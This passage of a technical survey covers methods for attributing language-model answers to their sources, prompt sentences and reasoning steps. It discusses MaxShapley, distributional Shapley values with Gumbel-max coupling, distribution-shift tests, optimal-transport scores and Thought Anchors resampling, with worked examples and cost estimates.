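Patel and colleagues tested MaxShapley on 295 questions from three datasets, each with six candidate sources, and had two people mark the relevant ones. They measured agreement by the Jaccard index, the number of sources in both selections divided by the number in either. On MuSiQUE, whose questions require several documents, MaxShapley reached 0.88 with GPT-4.1 nano. The full Shapley calculation had the model answer from every subset of the sources and a language model grade each answer. MaxShapley used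 5.4% as many tokens. Kernel SHAP needed 15 times as many tokens as MaxShapley for similar agreement.

MaxShapley's rankings also had a rank correlation above 0.5 with the full calculation's on two of the datasets, and a weaker one on the third. The average Jaccard index was just above 0.70 across all 2,417 answerable questions in MuSiQUE's development set, some of which require longer chains of reasoning.

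For 20 sources and five key points, the method needs 100 ratings, or 20 requests if the model rates one source against all the key points in each request. This takes far less computation than generating 2,688 new answers. However, the ratings come from a language model and can vary. In a test on 30 questions from each dataset, skipping the step that removes redundant key points changed the average Jaccard index by 0.02 to 0.13. In another small test, placing the relevant sources first raised the index by 0.12, so the method shuffles the sources before each request.

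Differences in wording can distort the full calculation. In one example, the model, given four relevant sources, answered that the writer Connie May Fowler was "definitely a memoirist", and the grader gave this answer 0.3. With an irrelevant source added, the model gave essentially the same answer in slightly different words, and the grader gave it 1.0. The irrelevant source therefore gets a marginal contribution of 0.7. The grades were identical in ten repetitions, so grading the same texts again wouldn't reveal the error. Generating several answers from each set of sources would help by averaging over different wordings.

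### What is lost without regenerating

MaxShapley's ratings show whether a source supports the answer, not whether the model used it. Cohen-Wang and colleagues call this kind of attribution corroborative. The biography gets the same credit for the fact that Temple was Chief of Protocol whether the fact came from the biography or from the model's training. A source that led the model to make a false statement gets no credit for it unless the source contains the same claim. The method also can't detect a source that made the model leave something out or refuse to answer, because the displayed answer contains no key point about the missing content.

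Because the value function's ratings are never negative, no source can receive a negative score for making the answer worse. The function also takes only the best single rating for a key point, so it can't account for two sources supporting the point together. Suppose one key point in the answer is that the actress who played Corliss Archer became Chief of Protocol. The film article and the list of protocol chiefs each prove half of this, and each might get a rating of 0.3. Their joint value is then also 0.3, although together they prove the whole statement.

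Support may be a better basis than influence for paying publishers, since a page that states a fact still has value when the model could have given that fact without it. A method based on support also needs a rule for valuing a second source for the same fact. In MaxShapley, the second source adds nothing to the total. Patel and colleagues describe a variant in which it does, but they warn that this variant could reward copies of the same text unless the search engine removes duplicates first.

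## Scores that are themselves distributions

Averaging over many answers reduces decoding noise, but the average doesn't show which answers turned into which others. *Explaining Probabilistic Models with Distributional Values* (Franceschi, Donini and colleagues, 2024) keeps this information by treating a coalition's payoff as a random output and a feature's score as a probability distribution over changes in that output. For one patch of a cat photograph, the score might be "dog" becoming "cat" with probability 0.2, "fox" becoming "cat" with probability 0.05, and no change with probability 0.75.

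Let ε stand for the random numbers that the program uses to draw an output. Each value of ε determines one output v(S, ε) for every coalition S. The stochastic marginal contribution of feature i to S is:

v(S ∪ {i}, ε) − v(S, ε)

Both terms use the same ε, which couples the two draws. To subtract "dog" from "cat", the method represents each class as a list of zeros with a single 1 in that class's position. The difference has a 1 for the new class and a −1 for the old one, or only zeros if the output stays the same.

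The distributional value ξ(i) is this difference when both ε and S are random. The usual Shapley or leave-one-out weights determine how often each S occurs. A feature's overall importance is the probability that adding it changes the output in any way:

importance(i) = 1 − P(ξ(i) = 0)

Each entry in the list is 1 when the model outputs the corresponding class and 0 otherwise, so its average over ε is the probability of that class. Averaging the differences ξ(i) over both ε and S therefore gives the ordinary Shapley or leave-one-out score for each class.

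### A yes/no answer

Suppose a model answers "yes" with probability 0.7 when a sentence is in the prompt and 0.4 when it isn't. To couple the draws, the program uses one random number between 0 and 1 for both prompts. Each answer is "yes" if the number is below that prompt's probability, so the two answers differ only when the number falls between 0.4 and 0.7. With independent draws, each prompt gets its own random number.

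| Effect of adding the sentence | Coupled draws | Independent draws |
|---|---|---|
| "No" becomes "yes" | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| "Yes" becomes "no" | 0 | 0.12 |
| Any change | 0.30 | 0.54 |
| Average change in "yes" | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The average is the same either way, but independent draws change the answer 54% of the time instead of 30%, and some of those changes go in the wrong direction.

Suppose the sentence has no effect, so the probability of "yes" is 0.4 with or without it. Coupled answers never differ, so the sentence gets an importance of zero. Independent answers differ with probability 2 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48, so a sentence with no effect would look almost as important as the one that raised the probability to 0.7. Franceschi and colleagues couple the draws for this reason.

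### What an average hides

In the paper's XOR game, the output is 1 when exactly one of two features is present and 0 otherwise. Adding a feature to the empty coalition changes the output from 0 to 1, while adding it to the other feature changes the output from 1 to 0. The Shapley value averages these changes, +1 and −1, so each feature gets zero. The distributional value gives each change a probability of one half, so both features have an importance of 1.

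This game is deterministic, so the Shapley value loses the information by averaging over coalitions, not over outputs. Leave-one-out gives each feature −1 and doesn't lose the information. The importances also sum to 2, so a reader can't treat them as shares of a total.

The cancellation can still happen when the scores are random. *Exact Shapley Attributions in Quadratic-time for FANOVA Gaussian Processes* (2025) uses stochastic Shapley values, which are sums of random marginal contributions with the usual weights. In the XOR game, this sum is still exactly zero.

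Franceschi and colleagues found a similar cancellation in census data. They explained a random forest's income prediction for one person, using another person's answers as the removal baseline. Race had a Shapley value close to zero, but the distributional value showed that it changed the prediction in both directions. On the test data, the model correctly identified 60.7% of high earners recorded as white and 46.1% of those recorded as Black. Changing only the recorded race moved these rates to 57.3% and 53.8%, so race did affect the model's predictions.

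### Coupling a choice among many words

A language model chooses among thousands of tokens, so the program needs a way to couple draws with more than two outcomes. Gumbel-max sampling does this in three steps:

1. Draw a random number for every token from the Gumbel distribution, a fixed bell-like curve with a long right tail.
2. Add each token's number to its log-probability.
3. Output the token with the highest total.

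The Gumbel-max method adds a random Gumbel number to each token's log-probability and picks the token with the highest total. This selects each token with exactly the model's probability. To couple two prompts, the program uses the same Gumbel numbers for both. Suppose "cat" has probability 0.6 and "dog" 0.4, and their Gumbel numbers are 0.2 and 0.5. The totals are −0.51 + 0.2 = −0.31 for "cat" and −0.92 + 0.5 = −0.42 for "dog", so the model outputs "cat". If removing a word from the prompt makes both probabilities 0.5, the totals become −0.49 for "cat" and −0.19 for "dog", so the model outputs "dog" instead.

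For a single choice, Franceschi and colleagues derive a formula that gives the probability of each change from the two sets of probabilities, without sampling.

They used it to test gender stereotypes in GPT-2, a model from 2019. The feature was the gender of a sentence's subject, with "he" as the baseline for "she". They averaged over several rephrasings of each sentence and limited the output to about 100 possible continuations.

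| Sentence and model | Probability of any change | Most likely change from "he" to "she" |
|---|---|---|
| Works as a …, GPT-2 | 0.80 | Pilot to nurse, 0.29 |
| Works as a …, GPT-2 XL | 0.46 | Lawyer to nurse, 0.07 |
| Wanted to go to the … with friends, GPT-2 | 0.28 | Game to school, 0.10 |
| Wanted to go to the … with friends, GPT-2 XL | 0.13 | Bar to house, 0.06 |

The distributional value shows which jobs "nurse" replaced as well as the rise in its probability, which is all an ordinary score would show. The exact figures depend on the list of continuations, which the researchers compiled partly by hand and stripped of common words such as articles.

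### Coupling whole texts

*Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2024) extends the coupling to complete answers. Their program saves the state of the random number generator at each position. After someone changes the prompt or an earlier word, the program generates the rest with the same Gumbel numbers at the same positions. Resetting the seed isn't enough when generation resumes partway through an answer, because the first new token would then get the numbers used for the first token of the original.

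In one test, Llama 3 8B wrote a story about Captain Lyra and her "trusty ship". When the researchers deleted "trusty" and regenerated the rest with the same random numbers, only the last few words changed. When they renamed the captain Maeve, the story matched the original for a sentence and then diverged. In the original, Lyra finds treasure and loses everyone she loves, while in the new version Maeve is reunited with a lost sailor.

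They then replaced random words in answers to 2,000 questions. For both Llama 3 8B and Ministral 8B, continuations generated with the original random numbers stayed closer to the original text than those with new ones. This comparison measures only similarity in wording, but it confirms that the coupling removes some of the chance differences.

When the analyst has a text but not the random numbers that produced it, *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) samples Gumbel numbers from those that would have made the model write that text. *Gumbel Machine* (McNichols, Scarlatos and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to student essays. It recovers numbers that fit an essay, changes the prompt to ask for a higher or lower score on one criterion, and uses the numbers to generate a new version that resembles the original. If the new version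 is longer than the essay, the method draws fresh numbers for the extra tokens.

### After the texts diverge

Once two texts differ, their shared random numbers lose much of their effect. Suppose the original has "sea" at position 50, partly because the random number for "sea" was high there. If the altered text has one extra word earlier on, "sea" would fit at position 51, where its number may be low. The later parts of the two texts therefore behave more and more like independent draws.

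Epidemic simulations have a related problem. *Realizing Common Random Numbers* (2026) explains that two runs with the same seed can diverge after one extra infection, because all later events then receive different random numbers. To prevent this, the paper ties random numbers to particular events rather than to the order in which they occur. This would be difficult for text, since two different stories have no common list of events.

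Divergence doesn't bias an average score, because each text is still a valid sample from the model. But it makes the probability that an answer changes at all a nearly useless score for long answers. If each token has a 1% chance of differing when all earlier tokens match, two 200-token answers differ somewhere with probability 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ = 0.87. A feature that slightly affects wording would seem almost as important as one that reverses the conclusion. The analyst can avoid this by reducing each answer to a category, such as its verdict, and recording how often one verdict becomes another.

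### How many samples coupling saves

Coupling also makes ordinary scores cheaper to estimate. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) compare the scores of two models, but the same algebra applies to one model with two prompts. If R and R′ are the scores of the two answers, then:

variance with independent draws = variance with coupled draws + 2 × covariance of R and R′ when coupled

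The covariance is positive if the same random numbers tend to make both answers good or both bad. In the yes/no example, the difference between two independent answers has a variance of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.45. Coupling reduces the variance to 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, so the analyst needs 53% fewer samples for the same precision. This variance is the decoding variance D from the discussion of sampling budgets.

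Corvelo Benz and colleagues needed 40% fewer samples to compare Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on computer science questions. The reduction reached 75% for the most similar models and disappeared for very different ones. Removing one sentence from a long prompt often changes the model's predictions only slightly, so attribution should also need fewer samples, but these experiments didn't test that. For a one-word answer, the analyst can read the probabilities directly instead of sampling.

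The program should share random numbers between the coalitions it compares, but draw new ones for each repetition and each question. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) had models answer multiple-choice questions many times. When all the questions in a round shared a seed, the answers to groups of unrelated questions tended to be right or wrong together, because random numbers that made the letter B more likely in one question made it more likely in the others. This pattern didn't appear in any of the 12 runs in which each answer had its own seed.

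### What a commercial interface would have to offer

Coupling is easy with an open model. According to Corvelo Benz and colleagues, the default sampler in the machine learning library PyTorch already uses Gumbel-max, so generating two complete answers from the same seed couples them.

A closed model's provider controls the random numbers. OpenAI's *How to make your completions outputs consistent with the new seed parameter* (2023) introduced a seed setting for "(mostly) consistent outputs". The setting was meant to repeat an answer to the same request, but coupling needs the same random numbers for different prompts. A developer on OpenAI's forum reports in *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?* that the company has since deprecated the setting in one interface and left it out of the newer one.

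The analyst could instead do the sampling, if the provider returns probabilities for the next token. For each token, the program would request the log-probabilities, add its own Gumbel noise, append the token with the highest total and send the longer text back. An answer of 200 tokens would take 200 requests, and the interface would have to let users continue a partly written answer. OpenAI documents an option that returns the log-probabilities of output tokens, but some closed models don't support such options, and sampling from a list of only the top few tokens would change the distribution. For most closed models, the realistic choice is therefore to draw independent answers and report only averages.

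### The coupling affects which changes appear

Franceschi and colleagues state that the distributional values don't depend on how the program turns random numbers into outputs, as long as each output has the right probability. This is true of the average change but not of the full distribution. Ravfogel and colleagues and Chatzi and colleagues point out that two samplers with identical probabilities can differ in what the model would have written.

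For example, suppose that adding a feature changes the probabilities of "cat", "dog" and "fox" from 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. Another standard sampler divides the line from 0 to 1 into one segment per word and picks the segment in which a single random number falls. Its results depend on the order of the segments:

| Sampler | Cat to dog | Dog to fox | Cat to fox | Any change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
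| Segments in the order cat, dog, fox | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Segments in the order dog, cat, fox | 0 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Gumbel-max | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.23 | 0.37 |

Each of the three samplers uses the same random numbers for both draws and produces the right probabilities. But reordering the vocabulary halves the feature's importance and replaces both reported changes with a different one.

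The usual argument for Gumbel-max is that it satisfies counterfactual stability, a condition Oberst and Sontag (2019) introduced in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*. The condition rules out a change from one word to another unless the second word's probability grew by a larger factor than the first's. This seems reasonable, and it leaves a single coupling when there are only two possible answers, as in the yes/no example, but with three or more it can allow several. Every change in the table satisfies it, including those from the segment samplers. Haugh and Singal (2022), in *Counterfactual Analysis in Dynamic Latent State Models*, showed that stability generally leaves a range of possible results and proposed reporting bounds.

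Whether draws are independent or coupled can affect practical conclusions. When Corvelo Benz and colleagues had GPT-4o judge pairs of answers, Llama 3.1 8B and a compressed version of it tied for first place under independent draws, but the original model ranked first alone under coupled draws.

Some conclusions hold under any coupling. In *Coupling without Communication and Drafter-Invariant Speculative Decoding*, Daliri, Musco and Suresh (2024) show that the smallest possible probability of a change is half the sum of the absolute changes in probability. In the animal example this is (0.3 + 0 + 0.3)/2 = 0.3. They also prove that if this minimum is d, the probability of a change under Gumbel-max is at most 2d/(1 + d), which is never more than twice the minimum. GPT-2's importance of 0.80 for the job sentences therefore implies a minimum of at least 0.67, so the large effect of gender isn't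 an artefact of the coupling. The pairing of "pilot" with "nurse" might be an artefact, since another coupling could match the probability that "pilot" loses with a different job.

Distributional values are also harder to read than ordinary scores. With ten classes, each feature has 90 possible changes, and with 100 continuations it has 9,900. Franceschi and colleagues acknowledge that the added complexity could mislead people and recommend the method only for knowledgeable users. Reporting just the importance and the most likely change makes the result easier to read, but both depend on the coupling. In a short report, it is safer to give the change in each answer's probability and the minimum probability that the answer changes, and to list specific changes only with the sampler that produced them.

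## Testing whether the output distribution has shifted

If an answer changes after an analyst deletes a sentence from the prompt, the deletion may not be the cause, because a model can also give different answers to the same prompt. In *Quantifying perturbation impacts for large language models*, Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2024) test the null hypothesis that the original and edited prompts produce the same distribution of answers. Their method, distribution-based perturbation analysis (DBPA), needs only the text of the answers, so it works with closed models.

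### From two sets of answers to a p-value

The method works as follows:

1. Sample k answers to the original prompt and k to the altered one, all independently.
2. Convert each answer to an embedding.
3. Compute the cosine similarity of every pair of original answers, and of every original answer with every altered one.
4. Measure how far apart these two sets of similarities are. This distance is the effect size.
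5. Shuffle all 2k answers, split them into two random groups of k and recompute the effect size. Do this B times.
6. Count the shuffles whose effect size is at least as large as the real one. The p-value is (1 + count) / (1 + B).

With 20 answers per prompt, step 3 gives 190 similarities within the original set and 400 across the two sets. The usual distance in step 4 is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure based on KL divergence. Shuffling reuses the same answers, so it needs no further calls to the model.

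The 2024 version of the test shuffled the similarities instead of the answers. This isn't valid because each answer appears in many pairs, so one odd answer lowers dozens of similarities together. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) corrected this. The test also requires independent answers, so coupled draws don't suit it.

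DBPA can miss a change in the output distribution because it doesn't compare the altered answers with one another. Suppose the original answers are half "yes" and half "no", and deleting a sentence makes them all "yes". Two original answers match half the time, and so do an original and an altered answer. The two sets of similarities therefore have the same distribution, and the test can't detect the change however many answers the analyst samples.

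### What the role-play experiment found

Rauba and colleagues asked nine models a healthcare question, with and without an instruction such as "Act as a doctor". They expected medical roles to leave the answers unchanged and other roles to change them. They used five random seeds but don't give the number of answers per prompt, which determines how small a shift the test can detect. The table shows the effect sizes for four of the models, all released before 2025. One, two and three stars mark p-values below 0.05, 0.01 and 0.001.

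| Role | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.41** |
| Nurse | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.24* |
| Medical practitioner | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.30* |
| Medical supervisor | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| Comedian | 0.32*** | 0.24 | 0.36*** | 0.23 |
| Robot from the future | 0.15 | 0.26* | 0.31** | 0.18 |
| NeurIPS reviewer | 0.28** | 0.28* | 0.30** | 0.19 |
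| Child | 0.27 | 0.33** | 0.19 | 0.14 |

The researchers conclude that smaller models are less robust. Gemma fits this, since it reacted to three medical roles and no others, but Llama-3.1-8B followed the expected pattern more closely than GPT-4 did.

The test misses many real changes, so a result without stars doesn't mean that nothing changed. When the researchers kept the prompt fixed and compared other models' answers with GPT-4's, only two models differed significantly. GPT-2 and MagicPrompt, a small model for writing image prompts, did not. Long prompts also made detection harder, and none of the eight roles had a significant effect at 800 or 900 tokens.

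The embedding model matters even more. For GPT-3.5, three of the eight roles had significant effects with OpenAI's ada-002 embeddings, but all eight did with each of three other embedding models. The effect size for "doctor" was 0.21 with ada-002, which was not significant, and 0.07 with the Jasper embedding model, which was significant at the 0.001 level. Effect sizes are therefore comparable only within one embedding model, and the apparent stability under medical roles may just reflect the choice of ada-002.

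The choice of distance had a similar effect. Three versions of the energy distance flagged all eight roles in a test where the Jensen-Shannon divergence flagged two, although the paper describes the significance results as consistent across distances.

### Ten sentences, ten tests

To apply DBPA to leave-one-out over ten sentences, an analyst samples answers to 11 prompts, the original and ten versions that each omit one sentence. At 100 answers per prompt, that is 1,100 answers in total, and the 100 for the original prompt are used in all ten tests.

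Suppose none of the ten sentences matters. At a threshold of 0.05, each test has a 5% chance of a false positive. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%. The tests are dependent because they share the original answers, so the figure differs, but it stays well above 5%. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.005 here, and keeps the overall chance at or below 5% even when the tests are dependent.

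A stricter threshold needs more shuffles and more answers. The p-value can't fall below 1/(1 + B), so reaching 0.005 takes at least 199 shuffles. With only four answers per prompt, there are just 70 ways to split the eight answers into two equal groups, so even unlimited shuffling can't bring the p-value much below 0.014. To keep an 80% chance of detecting a given effect, each test needs about 1.7 times as many answers when there are ten tests as when there is one, according to the sample-size formula in Rauba and colleagues.

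The stars in the role-play results don't include this correction. Across all nine models, 18 of the 72 results have at least one star. Correcting for the eight roles tested on each model lowers the significance threshold to 0.00625. At least seven of the 18 starred results don't meet it, including two of the three for GPT-3.5.

The analyst can use the p-value to discard sentences with no detectable effect, then rank the rest by effect size. The p-value shouldn't be the attribution score itself, because it depends on the number of answers as well as the size of the change, and with enough answers almost any deletion becomes significant.

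### The score of a sentence that does nothing

Effect sizes of this kind can't be negative, so sampling noise pushes them above zero even when nothing has changed. In the role-play table, the results without stars range from 0.14 to 0.27. Random splits of the same answers often give values as large as the 0.22 for "doctor" on GPT-4, so that value alone isn't evidence of a moderate effect.

The size of this bias is easy to calculate for KL divergence when each answer falls into one of K categories. Suppose both prompts produce category j with probability p(j), and let p̂(j) and q̂(j) be its observed shares in samples of n and m answers. If the samples are large:

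KL ≈ ½ Σ [p̂(j) − q̂(j)]² / p(j)

The squared difference averages p(j)(1 − p(j))(1/n + 1/m). Dividing by p(j) and summing over the categories leaves K − 1, so:

average KL ≈ (K − 1)/2 × (1/n + 1/m)

With five categories and 100 answers to each prompt, the estimated KL divergence averages about 2 × 0.02 = 0.04 even when the true divergence is zero. With 1,000 answers to each, the average falls to 0.004. With 100 answers each, about 5% of estimates exceed 0.095, the cut-off for a single test, and about 0.5% exceed 0.149, the cut-off for each of ten tests. Estimates of the Jensen-Shannon divergence have about a quarter of this bias.

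The approximation holds if the number of categories is fixed and each category is expected to appear at least several times in both samples. It fails when some answers are rare. An answer with probability 0.02 is absent from about 13% of samples of size 100. If the answer appears in the first sample but not in the second, the estimated KL divergence is infinite. Adding a small count to every category avoids this, but the bias then depends on that count. The formula is useless for long texts because almost every answer is unique.

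An effect size therefore needs to be compared with the value expected when nothing has changed. The analyst can shuffle the answers, as DBPA does, and subtract the average shuffled value, or sample a second set from the original prompt and compute the distance between the two sets from that prompt. KL scores for reasoning steps need the same correction. Averaging over many sentences or prompts won't remove the bias, because it always has the same sign.

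### Distances that take meaning into account

KL divergence treats a shift from "physician" to "doctor" like a shift from "physician" to "lawyer". Optimal transport distinguishes them. It treats a distribution as a pile of probability and finds the cheapest way to reshape one pile into another, where moving probability between similar words costs little. The minimum cost is the Wasserstein distance. In this invented example, moving from "physician" to "doctor" costs 0.1 per unit of probability and any other move costs 1:

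| Prompt | "physician" | "doctor" | "lawyer" | Probability moved | Transport cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | | |
| First sentence deleted | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.06 |
| Second sentence deleted | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 |

*GiLOT* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses optimal transport to compute leave-one-out scores. It measures how much the distribution over all possible generated sequences changes when each input token is left out, counting shifts between similar output tokens as smaller changes. On Llama models, GiLOT beat earlier methods on several faithfulness metrics. It needs the model's probabilities over the vocabulary, so unlike DBPA, it can't be used when a service returns only text.

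*Explaining Large Language Models with gSMILE* (Dehghani, Aslansefat and colleagues, 2025) also defines its score as a Wasserstein distance between output distributions, but its procedure generates only one answer per prompt. In practice, it computes the distance between the words of two texts, which is the least total movement in an embedding space needed to turn one text's words into the other's. gSMILE then fits a weighted linear model, as LIME does, to predict this distance from the words kept in the prompt.

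gSMILE's p-value also differs from DBPA's. It comes from reshuffling the embeddings of the two outputs, so with one answer per prompt it can't separate the effect of the prompt from decoding noise. The test could find a significant difference between two answers to the same prompt. gSMILE also leaves out altered prompts with high p-values, which discards evidence that a word doesn't matter.

To evaluate gSMILE, Dehghani and colleagues marked the key words in ten prompts and ran 64 altered versions of each prompt. gSMILE's scores separated key words from the others with an AUC of 0.84 for GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.1 70B, and 0.88 for Claude 2.1. In Picov and Goru's later test, gSMILE did no better than chance, so the earlier result may depend on the ten prompts used.

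The linear model also fitted worse with more altered prompts. For "What is the meaning of life?", it explained about 70% of the weighted variation in distances with 32 altered prompts, but only 24% to 43% with 256, depending on the language model. The paper also offers a correlation of 0.994 between the models' benchmark accuracy and their AUC as evidence of faithfulness. That correlation is based on three models, two of which have the same AUC, and a model's accuracy does not show which words influenced its answer.

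### Which phrase makes the answers vary

Deleting text can also change how much the answers vary. Entropy measures this variation. It is zero when the answer is always the same and one bit when two answers are equally likely. Lee, Yoon and Lee (2026), in *Localizing Input Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models via Shapley Values*, look for the ambiguous phrases responsible for it. Their method, ShaQ, clarifies phrases instead of removing them, so a coalition A is the set of phrases with a specified meaning:

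v(A) = entropy with no phrase clarified − average entropy with the phrases in A clarified

One of their examples is the question "How tall is the tallest building in the city?" Suppose "the city" is equally likely to mean either of two cities, and "how tall" is equally likely to include or exclude a mast. The first city's tower is 400 metres tall, or 450 with its mast, and the second city's is 300 metres and has no mast. The answers have an entropy of 1.5 bits. Specifying the city reduces this to an average of 0.5 bits, specifying whether to include the mast reduces it to 1 bit, and specifying both reduces it to zero. The Shapley values for the reduction in entropy are therefore 1 bit for "the city" and 0.5 bits for "how tall".

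A language model finds the ambiguous phrases and writes several readings of each. It then answers the question under every combination of readings, and a final step groups answers with the same meaning.

In theory, clarifying a phrase can't raise the average entropy of the answers, but it can appear to when the entropies are estimated from separate samples. Suppose a model gives answer A in 7 of 10 samples under one reading of a phrase and 5 of 10 under the other. The average entropy is 0.94 bits. If 20 fresh answers to the unclarified question split 16 to 4, their entropy is 0.72 bits, so the phrase's estimated contribution is −0.22 bits, even though the true contribution can't be negative.

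Lee and colleagues avoid this by never sampling the unclarified question. They pool the answers from the two readings, which gives a 12 to 8 split and an entropy of 0.97 bits, so the contribution is 0.03. With pooling, the contribution is never negative, because the entropy of a mixture of distributions is at least the average entropy of its parts.

The small-sample bias remains. Even if the two readings have no effect on the answers, their samples will differ by chance, and in this example the phrase would score about 0.04 bits on average. Pooling also assumes that the model's answers to the vague question are an even mix over the readings. A model that always assumes the first city would answer the vague question consistently, yet "the city" would still get a high score.

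On AmbiEnt, a dataset of ambiguous sentences, the total score separated ambiguous from unambiguous inputs with an AUC of 0.78 using GPT-5.4 mini, while leave-one-out reached 0.49, no better than chance. These results don't show that Shapley weighting caused the gap, because the two formulas are identical for an input with one ambiguous phrase. The paper estimates leave-one-out by sampling partly and fully clarified inputs separately, so some of the gap probably comes from inconsistent estimates. On AmbigQA, a set of ambiguous questions, the advantage was smaller. ShaQ beat an earlier method that scores the whole input by 0.66 to 0.61 with GPT-4, but scored slightly lower than that method with GPT-5.4 mini.

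### Small changes that reverse an answer

DBPA detects only changes that appear in the similarity scores. Rauba and colleagues acknowledge this and assume that the embeddings preserve meaning. But "Tenants may keep a cat" and "Tenants may not keep a cat" differ by one word and could have very similar embeddings. Suppose answers that allow the cat have an average similarity of 0.95 to one another, because their wording varies, and the same average similarity to answers that forbid it. The test could then find no shift even if deleting a sentence from the lease reversed every answer. Word-moving distances like gSMILE's have the further weakness of ignoring word order, so they give "the landlord sued the tenant" and "the tenant sued the landlord" a distance of zero.

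When the verdict matters, the analyst should sort the answers by verdict before comparing them. If 90 of 100 original answers allow the cat and 70 of 100 do after a deletion, the effect size is 20 percentage points and the p-value is below 0.001, which meets the threshold for ten tests. Sorting errors make a real change harder to detect, but they don't create false positives as long as the person or model sorting the answers doesn't know which prompt produced them.

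## Removing a reasoning step by resampling: Thought Anchors and Thought Branches

Most features so far have been parts of the prompt, but an analyst can also score sentences the model wrote itself. A reasoning model writes a chain of thought, often more than a hundred sentences long, before it answers. The task is to find which of these sentences led to the answer.

Deleting one sentence from a model's reasoning and keeping the rest is a poor way to measure that sentence's influence. Suppose a model decides in sentence 13 to convert a number to decimal and does the conversion in sentences 14 to 33. Deleting only sentence 13 leaves the conversion in place, so the answer hardly changes. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) instead removes the sentence and everything after it, then lets the model continue from that point. The replacement is therefore a sentence the model could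 plausibly have written next.

### Counterfactual importance

The score for a sentence S compares two sets of final answers:

1. Cut the reasoning just before S and sample 100 rollouts, each of which begins with a replacement sentence T.
2. Cut the reasoning just after S and sample another 100 rollouts.
3. Drop the rollouts from step 1 in which T means much the same as S. The test is whether the cosine similarity of their embeddings exceeds 0.8.
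4. Compute the KL divergence between the answers that remain from step 1 and the answers from step 2.

counterfactual importance(S) = KL[ p(answer | T unlike S) ‖ p(answer | S) ]

One of the problems asks how many binary digits the hexadecimal number 66666 has. The answer is 19, because each of the five hexadecimal digits takes four bits, but the first digit's leading zero doesn't count. In the trace, the model first arrives at 20. In sentence 13, it proposes to work out the decimal value and count the bits from there, and the share of rollouts that reach 19 rises sharply.

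The paper lists five replacements for sentence 13, two of which led to the right answer. One of those two repeats the original idea of converting the number to decimal. Counting its rollout as one without that idea would understate the idea's importance, so step 3 drops such cases.

Earlier studies often interrupted the model and forced it to answer at once. Bogdan and colleagues also tried this by adding the opening of a final-answer line after each sentence and sampling 100 answers. This method misses the role of sentence 13, because at that point the model has planned the conversion but hasn't done it. Calculations scored highest with forced answers. With full rollouts, a plan also gets credit for the calculations that follow from it, and a calculation gets little credit if the plan had already made it almost certain.

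### Which sentences mattered

Bogdan and colleagues studied R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a reasoning model from 2025. They chose ten problems from the MATH dataset that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, so that its reasoning could lead to either a correct or an incorrect answer. For each problem they took one correct and one incorrect trace. The 20 traces averaged 144.2 sentences and 4,208 tokens. They excluded sentences after the point where more than 98% of rollouts gave the same answer.

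A language model sorted the sentences into eight categories. Sentences containing plans or expressions of uncertainty, including backtracking such as "Wait, I made a mistake", had higher counterfactual importance than those containing calculations or recalled facts. R1-Distill-Llama-8B showed the same pattern on the same ten problems.

Sampling noise is unlikely to explain this pattern. Estimates of KL divergence are biased upwards, more so with fewer rollouts. The model tended to replace calculations with similar sentences, so step 3 left fewer rollouts for calculations than for plans. The bias should therefore have raised the scores of calculations more, unless plans tended to come at points where the model's final answers varied more.

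The similarity filter is a more serious concern. The threshold of 0.8 is the median similarity between the original sentences and their replacements, so about half of all replacements count as different regardless of their meaning. Two calculations that end in "19 bits" and "20 bits" could have nearly identical embeddings. The filter would then drop the rollouts in which the calculation gave a different result, making the calculation look less important than it was.

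The same rollouts can also show how a sentence S affects a later one. The score is the probability that a sentence similar to the later one appears when S is present, minus that probability when the model has replaced S. In a trace about counting the digits in page numbers, the remark that a difference seemed "quite large" raised the probability of several later checks by 0.25 to 0.32. An earlier summary of one of the counts lowered the probability of rechecking part of that count by 0.22.

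Bogdan and colleagues compared these effects with the results of blocking attention. For each sentence, they prevented all later tokens from attending to it and measured how much the predictions for each later sentence changed. The two sets of scores had an average rank correlation of 0.20, or 0.34 for pairs of sentences fewer than five sentences apart. The correlation was positive in 19 of the 20 traces.

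*Thought Anchors* calls this correlation substantial, given that blocking measures direct effects, resampling measures total effects, and the resampling scores are noisy. But 0.20 is too weak to substitute one method for the other, and some of the correlation may reflect distance, if nearby sentences tend to have larger effects under both methods. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) used the attention scores to predict which steps in a trace are logically connected, with QwQ-32B on competition problems. The scores were better than random guessing but not significantly better than picking the nearest steps.

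### Thirty million tokens for one trace

The cost of resampling a whole trace is easy to estimate. A rollout that starts at a random sentence has to generate about half of the trace again, or 2,104 tokens for the average trace here. With 144 starting points and 100 rollouts from each:

144 × 100 × 2,104 ≈ 30 million tokens

That is about 7,200 times the length of the original trace, and the 20 traces would take about 600 million tokens. The estimate already assumes that the program uses each set of rollouts twice, since the rollouts that start after one sentence also start before the next. Skipping the sentences that come after the model has settled on an answer reduces the number of tokens.

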